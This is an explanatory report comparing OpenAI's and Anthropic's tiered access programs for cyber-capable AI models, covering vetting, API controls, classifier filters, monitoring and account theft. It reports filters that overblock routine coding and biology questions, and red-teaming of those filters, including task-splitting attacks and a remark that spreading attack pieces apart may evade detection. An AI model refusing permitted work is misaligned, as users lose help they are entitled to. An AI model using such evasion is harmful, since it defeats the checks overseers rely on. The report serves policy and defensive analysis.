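Low-maturity critical actors, such as many energy, water and transport operators, provide essential services but lack the staff to adopt AI tools. Force multipliers, such as independent security researchers, can find flaws in software that millions use, though few people depend on the researchers' own computers. The framework gives access first to keystone defenders and low-maturity critical actors, then to force multipliers.

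The baseline can conflict with that order. A water utility belongs near the front because it is critical, but one with a single IT administrator probably has no system for overseeing how staff use an AI model. The framework addresses this with extra support for such organizations and access for companies that protect many of them at once. Approving one firm that monitors networks for hundreds of customers can benefit all of them.

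In a sample set of tiers for managed access, keystone defenders might get the full model with minimal safeguards and be allowed to automate even clearly malicious operations. Smaller security vendors, startups and security researchers could develop a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real, but couldn't get a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else would get the ordinary model. The examples don't include hospitals or water utilities, although the middle tier is open to "other trusted actors".

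### OpenAI's path to Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with separate routes for individuals and organizations. As OpenAI later described it, individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals on security tasks, while a limited set of partner organizations got more permissive models. Individuals seem to have needed little beyond proof of identity to count as defenders.

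In April the company added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders, and reserved a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tiers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, this model refused less than ordinary GPT-5.4. It could also look for flaws and malware in compiled software, the form in which most companies ship their programs, without needing the original code.

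Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) set out the principle that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The organizations it named were mostly large, including Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, and several would count as keystone defenders under the 2025 framework. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for its models. Some of the first credits went to two organizations that look like force multipliers, Semgrep, which works on the security of components that other software depends on, and Trail of Bits, which researches vulnerabilities.

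By May, OpenAI was recommending its general model GPT-5.5, with trusted access switched on, to most security teams. It kept GPT-5.5-Cyber for a smaller group that had passed stricter checks. Even for verified defenders, OpenAI continued to block uses such as stealing passwords, deploying malware, hiding inside a network and breaking into systems without permission, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*.

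Daybreak also launched in May, and OpenAI added its two current tiers on 10 August, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported. Members of Daybreak Blue use OpenAI's general models with fewer refusals on defensive work. Members of Daybreak Red may also practice attacks, and they get models trained specifically for security. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* described these models as for "those in the inner circle".

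The benefit of Blue membership depends on the model. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less for Blue members. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra generally refuse Blue members as often as other customers and refuse less only for Red members. In November OpenAI said it was working on reducing refusals for Blue members on the first Astra model. By the end of the month it had done so only for Blue users inside organizations that also had Red approval. A small security team with only Blue access is therefore using an older model for its hardest work. OpenAI seems to reduce refusals on each new model first for the members it has checked most thoroughly.

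Every Red organization can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but the stronger GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval. OpenAI also states that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic first gave its Mythos models to organizations it chose for Project Glasswing. A separate program reduced blocks on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. In October, Anthropic merged the two into one program with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

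All three tiers include the same models, including Mythos, but they allow different kinds of work. Defense Access covers tasks that follow from someone else's attack or mistake, such as responding to a break-in, analyzing malware or checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds attacks that the system's owner has agreed to, including penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and red teaming (in which staff play the part of a real attacker). Specialized Access is for testing systems whose failure could endanger the public or the economy. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) lists power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks as examples.

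Red Team Access is much less restricted than Defense Access. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports Anthropic's results on a test of multi-stage attacks. The Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts. The Red Team safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards. On that test, at least, an impostor in the Red Team tier would get the model's full attacking ability, so Anthropic has good reason to ask Red Team applicants for more proof.

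The table sets the two companies' tiers side by side as of early December 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | What stays blocked or forbidden | How the company checks applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development | ID or business check, description of the work, a statement about login security |
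| Anthropic Red Team | Organizations only, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, mass destruction of data or devices | The Defense checks, plus proof of testing work and a statement that staff have passed background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized | Organizations with authority to test critical systems, up to 25 users | Testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | The same acts as for Red Team | In-depth review together with the US government |
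| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on defensive work with some general models | Security-specific models; in most cases, reduced refusals on the newest general models | ID check and hardware key for individuals, review of the organization for companies |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses only, apart from a few individual exceptions | Penetration testing, exploit development, GPT-5.6 Cyber, fewer refusals on the newest general models | GPT-6 Cyber without separate approval, testing without the owner's permission | Separate approval with stronger verification |

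The most important line in both schemes is between studying attacks and carrying them out, and neither company lets individuals apply for access beyond that line. This is stricter than the sample tiers in the 2025 framework, which let a vetted researcher write a proof-of-concept exploit.

### Evidence and grounds for refusal

Anthropic publishes a fairly specific list of evidence for its Red Team tier. A company with its own red team must show that it runs a real security program, for instance with a recognized certificate or a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs certified testers, public work by the team or a redacted report of an internal test. Anthropic prefers sources it can check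 independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

OpenAI weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor resembles the framework's idea of a force multiplier, because it favors people whose work protects others. But OpenAI publishes no thresholds, so an applicant can't tell how much of this work would be enough, or whether strength on one factor makes up for weakness on another.

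A precise list of requirements helps honest applicants prepare and see what they lacked, but impostors can also use it to learn which documents to collect. OpenAI's factors are not specific enough to help either group much.

In October, Anthropic also gave a general reason for turning organizations away: the legal environment in which they operate, including the risk that someone could force them to hand over their access. A Red Team applicant with every listed certificate could still be rejected on this ground. The company also takes "a more cautious approach" to organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, since they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses. Many countries' most skilled defenders work for such customers, so this rule probably excludes some people who would have high priority under the framework, which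 includes cybersecurity agencies such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre among its keystone defenders.

In July, Anthropic told applicants that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". Refused applicants can now reapply after seven days. Those who request a high tier but qualify only for a lower one get the lower tier while the review continues.

When either company approves an organization, an administrator there largely decides which staff get access. Anthropic limits Red Team and Specialized users to the team named in the application, but relies on the organization's word that those people have passed background checks.

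### Applying or being invited

A developer can open applications to anyone and check applicants largely by machine, as OpenAI did for individuals in February 2026. It can also choose the defenders itself, as Anthropic did for Glasswing in April.

Invitation works well when a few organizations protect most people. A developer can identify important companies such as Microsoft and Apple without an application process, and it can watch a few dozen accounts far more closely than several thousand. Invitation is also fast. Anthropic wanted its partners to find and fix flaws before similar models reached attackers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. A small group can therefore do a great deal with early access, but this doesn't show that a larger group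 would have done less.

Invitation is a weak method because developers mostly invite organizations they have heard of. They may never hear of a skilled researcher in a small country, or a volunteer who maintains a program that thousands of companies use. Anthropic widened Glasswing in June, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported, but the program still covered very little of the world's critical infrastructure. A company that chooses who gets access will also be suspected of favoring its customers.

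Open application reaches people the developer would not have thought of. Automated checks also cost little per person, so a program can admit thousands. Some attackers will still pass. In the hypothetical example in the section on identity checks, attackers made up about 0.1% of those approved, which would be about five in a program of 5,000. Whether this is acceptable depends on what those five can do with their access. If the model only refuses a little less on malware analysis, they gain little that helps them attack. If it writes working exploits, five may be far too many.

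This is probably why the two companies have moved toward the same arrangement from opposite directions. Both let individuals apply for the lower tier, limit higher tiers to organizations that they review more closely, and keep the strongest capabilities for a few. Glasswing's members, who joined by invitation, moved into Anthropic's Specialized tier without reapproval for the current models, whereas a new applicant has to describe what it can't do with Red Team Access and then wait for a review with no target date.

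Neither method does much for an organization with nobody to run the model. Anthropic has tried to reach such organizations by giving them the model's results instead. It considers direct access the riskiest kind, because a user can try to steer the model toward harm. A security product that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a suggested patch leaves far less room for that. A utility can buy such a product without qualifying for access itself, since only the product's maker has to qualify. In its October announcement of a "Cyber Mission", Anthropic (2026) also offered on-site engineers to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks, and free regular scans to open-source projects. These offers come close to the adoption support that the 2025 framework recommends for low-maturity critical actors.

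### Three applicants

#### A hospital's two-person security team

The hospital's two security staff may not need a special program, because Anthropic's ordinary models will review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. But they would run into blocks in an emergency, when they need to take apart the ransomware that has just locked the patient records. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, which is a long time for a hospital in that position, so they would do better to apply beforehand.

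A regional hospital would probably get Defense Access, since Todd lists such hospitals among the organizations that may apply. An administrator would have to submit the application, pass a business check and state that staff log in with more than a password. From 15 December 2026 those logins must also resist phishing, which could be the hardest condition for a hospital with old systems. On Anthropic's Team plan, approval applies to every user, so receptionists would get the reduced safeguards along with the security staff. A hospital that wanted to limit access to its security staff would need an enterprise or developer account.

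The hospital almost certainly can't get Red Team Access, which is for teams whose core work is offensive security. Anthropic tells organizations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply instead. Under Anthropic's rules, running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify the hospital for Specialized Access, the top tier.

OpenAI's decision is harder to predict. The hospital could apply for Blue, and OpenAI may ask about its security capabilities and planned work. OpenAI's rules set no minimum size and require no certificate, but they don't explain how the company would judge whether a hospital that mainly protects itself and its patients can strengthen the broader ecosystem. The two staff couldn't qualify as individual members using accounts that an enterprise manages, because the security setting that individual members must switch on isn't available for those accounts.

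#### A freelance researcher with no published record

A freelancer can apply only for the lower tier at either company. At Anthropic that means a paid plan, the usual identity check and a description of the work. Published accounts differ on whether this is enough. In October both Todd and Claims Journal wrote that Defense Access was for researchers "with a record of reported vulnerabilities", which the freelancer lacks. Anthropic's December rules list individual researchers without that condition. However, Anthropic advises applicants to make sure any bug-bounty profile they link to is publicly visible, so a reviewer may still look for a record. The rules don't cover applicants who have nothing to link to.

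OpenAI doesn't mention a published record. The freelancer must be at least 18 and needs a paid plan, a hardware key and an identity check. The February program suggests these might be enough, but OpenAI now warns that completing the steps doesn't guarantee approval. The outcome may depend on how the freelancer describes the work, or on details of the check that OpenAI doesn't disclose.

If both companies approved the freelancer, Anthropic would provide its latest Mythos model for a limited range of defensive tasks, while OpenAI would reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither program would support writing an exploit, although bug bounties often require one as proof that a flaw is real. Newcomers to the field may therefore struggle to build a record that convinces reviewers.

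#### A penetration-testing firm

Anthropic's Red Team rules describe established testing firms more clearly than any other kind of applicant. Such a firm needs one proof in its own name, which can be an accreditation for testers, full membership of an international association of incident-response teams, authority to issue entries in the public catalog of known flaws (the CVE list), or recent credit for a flaw in that catalog. Credit for a single flaw is much easier to get than an accreditation, and it is becoming weaker evidence now that AI models find flaws in large numbers, since an impostor with a capable open-weight model might earn it.

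A smaller firm without any of those proofs can still apply if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two testers with recognized certificates and can show a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. These conditions make it harder to invent a company to gain access, but they also exclude newly founded firms and testers who work alone, however good they are. All Red Team applicants must also state that they control the devices their staff use and run background checks. Meeting every condition does not guarantee approval. Anthropic aims to complete these reviews in two weeks, but high demand was causing delays in December.

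The firm needs a further approval to use the model in its main business, because Anthropic's tiers cover work on an organization's own systems. Testing a client's network counts as what Anthropic calls a managed service. The firm's own staff must operate the model, and the client receives only a finished report that staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to answer applications for this approval in about a week. A firm that serves clients without it breaks the terms and can lose its place in the program.

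OpenAI's rules for the same firm seem to conflict. Red is open to businesses for authorized penetration testing, and members may test systems they don't own with explicit permission. But the rules also limit Daybreak to internal use and forbid extending it to customers or customer-facing work, which could cover everything a testing firm does. The rules direct businesses with such work to a separate partner program. *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) describes the August expansion as giving approved defenders more room to offer managed services. Under the published rules, a firm with Red approval can't be sure it may use the model on a client's server, even with the client's written consent.

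## Giving different users different limits on the same model

When Anthropic approves a penetration-testing firm, the firm's staff use the same model as the public, with fewer filters around it. OpenAI does the same with some of its models, but it also trains separate models that refuse less and reserves them for approved customers.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic charged the same price for both in June. It has kept the arrangement since, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the November pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as one underlying model.

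Suppose the contractor who tests the hospital's servers asks Fable 5 to write a working exploit for the flaw in the patient-records program. Two filters check for hacking. The first is a probe, a small detector that Anthropic runs on all traffic and that examines the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The second is a separate language model, trained by Anthropic on examples of harmful exchanges, which checks only the conversations the probe flags. The two results together determine whether Fable may continue.

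If the contractor is using Anthropic's website or apps, Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead, with a notice. Through the API, the contractor by default gets only a refusal, with a category for the reason. Programmers can make their software try a weaker model after a refusal, or ask Anthropic to reroute such requests automatically. Without either option, a security product could stop in the middle of a job.

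Rerouting removes most of the hacking ability. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to turn crashes in Firefox 147 into working exploits. Mythos 5 with its safeguards off succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic's hacking tests consistently triggered the filters, so the company concluded that Fable was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8.

An approved defender who sends the same request to Mythos 5 gets an answer from the full model, because Anthropic has lifted the hacking filters for that account. The filters work by topic, so Anthropic can lift one set and keep the others. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned to let selected biologists use the model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the hacking filters still on. The three access tiers for security work differ in their hacking filters.

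Since these filters are separate from the model, Anthropic can change a customer's limits without retraining it. But the filters wouldn't help if someone stole the weights, because Fable without its filters is Mythos. According to the system card, a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

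### A request through OpenAI's controls

Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak program changes nothing until the customer turns it on. Suppose a bank's security team has approval for Daybreak Red and wants GPT-6 Cyber to look for flaws in the bank's own payment software. According to OpenAI, a request through the API has to meet five conditions:

1. **The organization.** OpenAI must have approved the bank's account for Red.
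2. **The project.** API customers divide their work into projects, and each project has its own keys, which programs use like passwords. An owner of the bank's account has to switch on Red for one named project. The default project isn't eligible, and someone who owns only the project can't change the setting.
3. **The request.** Each request must carry a setting called `access_programs.cyber` with the value `daybreak_red`.
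4. **The model.** The request must name GPT-6 Cyber, and the bank needs separate approval for that model. Choosing Red in the request doesn't switch the bank to a stronger model.
5. **The network address.** The request must come from an internet address on an approved list. OpenAI requires this for GPT-6 Cyber.

Access is simpler in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. An administrator decides which staff may use Daybreak, and those staff then turn on a toggle that is off by default.

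The project setting matters because one company account often serves several purposes. The bank may run a customer chatbot on the same account, and OpenAI tells companies to keep Daybreak off for anything outsiders can reach. The settings also limit the damage from a leaked key. A thief with a key from the chatbot's project still faces the ordinary safeguards. Even a key from the right project won't work with GPT-6 Cyber unless the thief also sends requests from the bank's network.

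The drawback is that an approved team can miss one setting and get the same refusals as everyone else. For example, a customer with Red approval must still choose the Blue setting when using GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI also warns that an ordinary answer from GPT-6.1 Terra doesn't confirm that Daybreak is on. So a security analyst who gets a refusal may not know whether the request was too risky or a colleague forgot to save a setting.

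### Which models refuse less in each tier

OpenAI loosened the following models for each tier as of late November 2026.

| Model | Ordinary customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
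| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Only customers who already had approval |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

"Fewer refusals" can mean less screening of requests or a model trained to refuse less. OpenAI screens requests with system-level safeguards, which are separate from the model, and also trains the model itself to refuse. Blue access to GPT-5.6 Sol removed the screening but left the training unchanged.

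In August, OpenAI measured how much difference each change made by sending its models requests for advanced hacking work, such as combining several exploits into one attack or getting around a login, and counting how often they complied. For ordinary customers, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, compared with 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for Red members, completed 57.3%, and its successor GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the screening made almost no difference on this kind of work because the model still refused. The test provides little information about malware analysis or code review, the tasks Blue is meant for.

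When GPT-5.6 Sol refused a task, it was seldom because it lacked the skill. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into full exploits, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6 Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns. Cyber did better on an easier exploit test but worse on one that also graded the written report, apparently because its reports were shorter. For some tasks, Red members mainly get a model that is more willing to help.

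Even Red members get some refusals. OpenAI may slow a request, send it to a weaker model or return an error, and the model itself may refuse it.

### Testing Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic needed evidence that Fable's filters would hold, since anyone who got around them would have access to a large part of Mythos's capabilities. The system card shows that most of the 1,000 hours of outside attempts Anthropic cited at launch were spent on a stand-in, Opus 4.8 with filters much like Fable's. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts against the stand-in and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked for only one fairly simple task. A private contest against Fable itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

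Unlike real attackers, the contestants couldn't use the API, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't go back a step after a block. Anthropic therefore also built an automated attacker that could go back a step and could break a task into small pieces over as many as 400 turns. It completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, and 5% against Fable 5.

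The UK's AI Security Institute got further than the contestants. Within hours its testers found a way to get answers to single questions about attacks, and after about two more days they could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack. They couldn't reliably get a complete one before Fable's release, and their work was continuing. The institute cautioned that the time it needed doesn't measure how strong the safeguards are, because it was adapting its methods to a new kind of test. Still, Anthropic had said it expected the filters to hold for several days against top experts, and the institute's partial success took about that long.

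Long attacks also seem easier to catch than short ones. Fable's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs when Anthropic tested them with ExploitBench, but took an average of 27 turns to do so. 10a Labs, an outside firm that spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past the filters, found that they reacted to the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared together. An attacker might therefore try to avoid detection by keeping the pieces separate.

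### Monitoring and stored data

Anthropic keeps records mainly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a system that deletes each exchange after checking it can't connect exchanges across days and accounts. Anthropic has also seen thieves use business customers' logins, which is hard to detect without a record to compare with.

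Customers of both Fable and Mythos must let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days, even if they reach the models through another company's cloud service. Anthropic says it doesn't train on the data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

Many businesses found this hard to accept, particularly in regulated industries. Some had zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer keeps no copy of their requests. Law firms and drug companies have rules about who may read privileged documents or safety reports. A company that lets another supplier store its data may have to notify its customers and update their contracts.

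Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began introducing in phases in fall 2026. Customers can store the records in their own cloud account and encrypt them with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the records for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins and sends anything it flags to the customer's staff for review, so no Anthropic employee has to read the records. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 companies, including several of the largest US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that these were a self-selected group of large buyers.

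Sending the flags to the customer should work well when someone has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It would work much less well if the customer were the attacker. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether it would cut off a customer that ignored its flags.

Anthropic has also made exceptions while the new system is unfinished. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no stored data, and eligible members of the security program who already had a no-storage agreement can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic therefore lacks the records it considers necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse for some of the people with the loosest limits. It may think vetting these customers makes up for the missing records.

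Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak does not change a customer's existing data retention agreement. However, a project without data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber only after setting up Private Safety Processing, which is presumably a way to run safety checks without keeping ordinary records.

A second reason to watch customers with looser limits is that the model itself may do something harmful. OpenAI warned in August that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use an automatic reviewer in Codex, which checks actions that need extra permissions before the model takes them and can block destructive ones. It also advises customers to run security work away from live systems and the open internet, and to write down which systems and actions they have authorized.

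If monitoring finds a problem, the developer can withdraw access. OpenAI revokes approval for policy reasons and for lapsed security settings, and sends the member a notice explaining what they can do next. People who lose Daybreak can still use ChatGPT with its ordinary safeguards, so revocation is usually much less severe than a full ban.

### Selling findings instead of access

Developers can avoid some of this monitoring by selling the result of a task and keeping the model to themselves. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws. In June, when it ran on Opus 4.8, CyberScoop reported that customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with it in three weeks. Anthropic let it run on Mythos 5 from 21 August, and it now runs on Mythos 5.2.

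A customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan chooses a collection of code, and Mythos scans it. The customer gets a list of flaws, each with its type, a severity rating, the model's confidence rating, and a suggested fix. Customers can't send Mythos messages, so a hospital programmer, for example, can't ask it for an exploit that proves a flaw is real. The programmer can get help with the repair from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, using whichever models the hospital already has. A person must approve each patch.

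This arrangement greatly reduces the risk of jailbreaks because customers can't enter their own prompts. Anthropic intends the product for code that customers own, but they could still submit someone else's, since much software is public and anyone can copy it. A list of unpatched flaws in another party's program is valuable to an attacker even without exploits, which a capable criminal could write with another tool. Enterprise customers are known businesses with contracts, which is some deterrent.

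Security firms that build Mythos into their own products work the same way, and both they and Anthropic check that the model stays within its defined job. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar program, the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, whose members include the consulting firm Accenture. Partners can either build OpenAI's models into a product that gives customers a limited set of outputs, or have their own trained staff operate the model and give customers the results. The second option allows open-ended work such as testing a client's defenses, but the client has to pay for skilled people as well as software.

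Selling results suits tasks with a clear finished product, such as a patch or an alert, but not research, where each answer determines the next question. A researcher studying a new type of flaw still needs access to a model.

### Legitimate work that the filters block

Most users have no security role and never apply for looser limits. The limits affect them when filters mistake their work for something dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", a person who gets slightly past the filters usually reaches only harmless help. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

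In June, after a jailbreak report led to a government order, Anthropic had to tighten the filters further. It trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

The problem was worse in biology at first. Silicon Canals reported that, within a day of its release, Fable 5 was sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to the weaker model. Anthropic had expected this and, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), accepted it because the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In August it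 reported that biology-related rerouting had fallen by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers most questions about lab results and symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

The improvement for hacking came with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of the drop came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Requests to write exploits, run penetration tests or find flaws in compiled software still go to an Opus model.

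These percentages are less informative than they look. Anthropic describes the 60% as a drop in all interventions and also as a drop in mistaken ones (false positives), and it does much the same with the 85%. Both descriptions can be right only if nearly all the interventions that disappeared were mistakes. Both figures also compare new filters with old ones, and there is no public figure for how often the old filters were wrong. The original number, fewer than 5% of sessions, includes both correct and mistaken blocks.

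Anthropic has tested both versions of the same model on benchmarks, which gives a rough idea of what ordinary users lose. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on. If the test resembles their work, programmers with no interest in hacking might lose about one in twelve of the tasks the model could otherwise do. On a science test in November, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. That gap is too small to mean much, since Anthropic had estimated the error on earlier scores in the same test at around four points.

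Fable 5 also had a filter against helping rival companies build powerful AI models, which Anthropic at first applied without telling users. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company's admission that this was "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden filter can be narrower because attackers don't learn when they have triggered it. Within days of the launch, Anthropic switched to a visible filter that let users know when it was affecting their answers, but warned that it would catch more legitimate machine-learning work.

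*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card posted on the forum LessWrong, called the safeguards for hacking, biology and AI development "overeager" and imprecise. It also noted that nobody had to use Fable, since Opus 4.8 remained available on its old terms. This is a fair defense of the launch, but it weakens as Fable improves, because people whose work triggers the filters fall further behind everyone else.

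### Removing the training data

Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This method requires no information about the user. The model then scored lower on a hacking test, but it could still do most of the tasks.

Much of the ability survived, which fits Anthropic's explanation that hacking skill comes largely from general skill at coding and reasoning. Moonshot did not want to remove that general skill. A developer could presumably remove more data, but that might make the model worse at ordinary programming.

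Removing the data spares users the ID check and the mistaken block, and it doesn't require anyone to store their conversations. It also still works now that the model's weights are public, which Moonshot released in November. Anyone running the model on their own computer can leave out a separate classifier, but they would have to train the model further to teach it the missing material. Someone with enough skill and computing power could do that, since material about cyberattacks is easy to find.

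However, the hospital's contractor loses as much ability as the thief and has no program to apply to for it. The loss is also harder to notice. A Fable user gets a notice when a weaker model takes over, but a Kimi user whose security review misses a flaw cannot tell that missing training data was the reason. OpenAI does the opposite for its Red members, giving GPT-5.6 Cyber extra training in finding and exploiting flaws and letting only approved customers use it.

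## Stolen, shared and resold access

OpenAI's stronger security models stay restricted only as long as approved customers are the ones using them. Outsiders can get in by stealing a customer's account or through a company that works for the developer. Resellers open accounts under false names and sell access to them, and rival companies collect a model's answers in bulk to train their own models. Incidents of all these kinds became public in 2026, although the account thefts that Anthropic described affected ordinary customers, not vetted defenders.

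### Stolen keys

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including several in which attackers ran Claude on stolen API keys. People thought to work with ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals companies' data and demands money to keep it private, took API keys during break-ins. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A lone hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic counted 42 targets, and the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them.

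Anthropic banned the accounts it tied to ShinyHunters, added measures to catch the same people if they return, and worked with victims and authorities. The thieves did not break into Anthropic. They took the keys from customers, who often expose them by accident in apps or public code. One stolen key kept working for three weeks, which is a long time. The reason may be that the thief's requests arrived under the name of a real customer that was also doing legitimate work.

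A criminal with a stolen key can sell it, use computing time that someone else pays for, and act under the owner's name. A key stolen from an approved defender would also come with looser limits. In the hacking cases Anthropic described, attackers used only its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. A Red member's key could give them GPT-5.6 Cyber, which would be much more useful to them because it carries out nearly all of the advanced hacking requests that the ordinary model refuses.

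Someone who steals a vetted firm's access would also get the permissions granted to that firm, and might be harder to spot. A penetration-testing firm writes exploits every day, so new ones would attract less notice than they would from a shop's chatbot. Anthropic reports that some groups already try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs. Approved firms may not be prepared for this. *The waitlist is not the control* (Kale, 2026) argues that a vendor's decision to admit a company doesn't make the company ready for this kind of AI.

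OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to use hardware keys, which stop a thief who has only a password. The keys do less for software that uses the API, according to *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, a comment by the research firm Forrester. Programs couldn't run unattended if every request needed a person to touch a key, but if one touch covers many requests, someone who steals the open session gets in without the key. Forrester also warned that the keys may be unavailable in some countries, which would shut out defenders there.

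OpenAI's list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber closes part of this gap. It would probably not stop someone who is already inside the customer's network, as a person who steals keys during a break-in may well be. The developer or the customer then has to notice unusual activity on the account. Anthropic requires stored records for its strongest models for this purpose.

### The Mythos Preview leak

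Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and gave just over 40 organizations exclusive access to Claude Mythos Preview. Members of a private Discord group told Bloomberg that they gained access to the model the same day, according to Tech Brew (2026). The group used the access of one member, a contractor for Anthropic, and worked out where to find the model with the help of information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup (Fortune, 2026).

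The group was small and reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it used the model continuously for about two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published the story. Anthropic said then that it was "investigating a report" of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems. This wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the leak from the press, though the company may have known more than it said. Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

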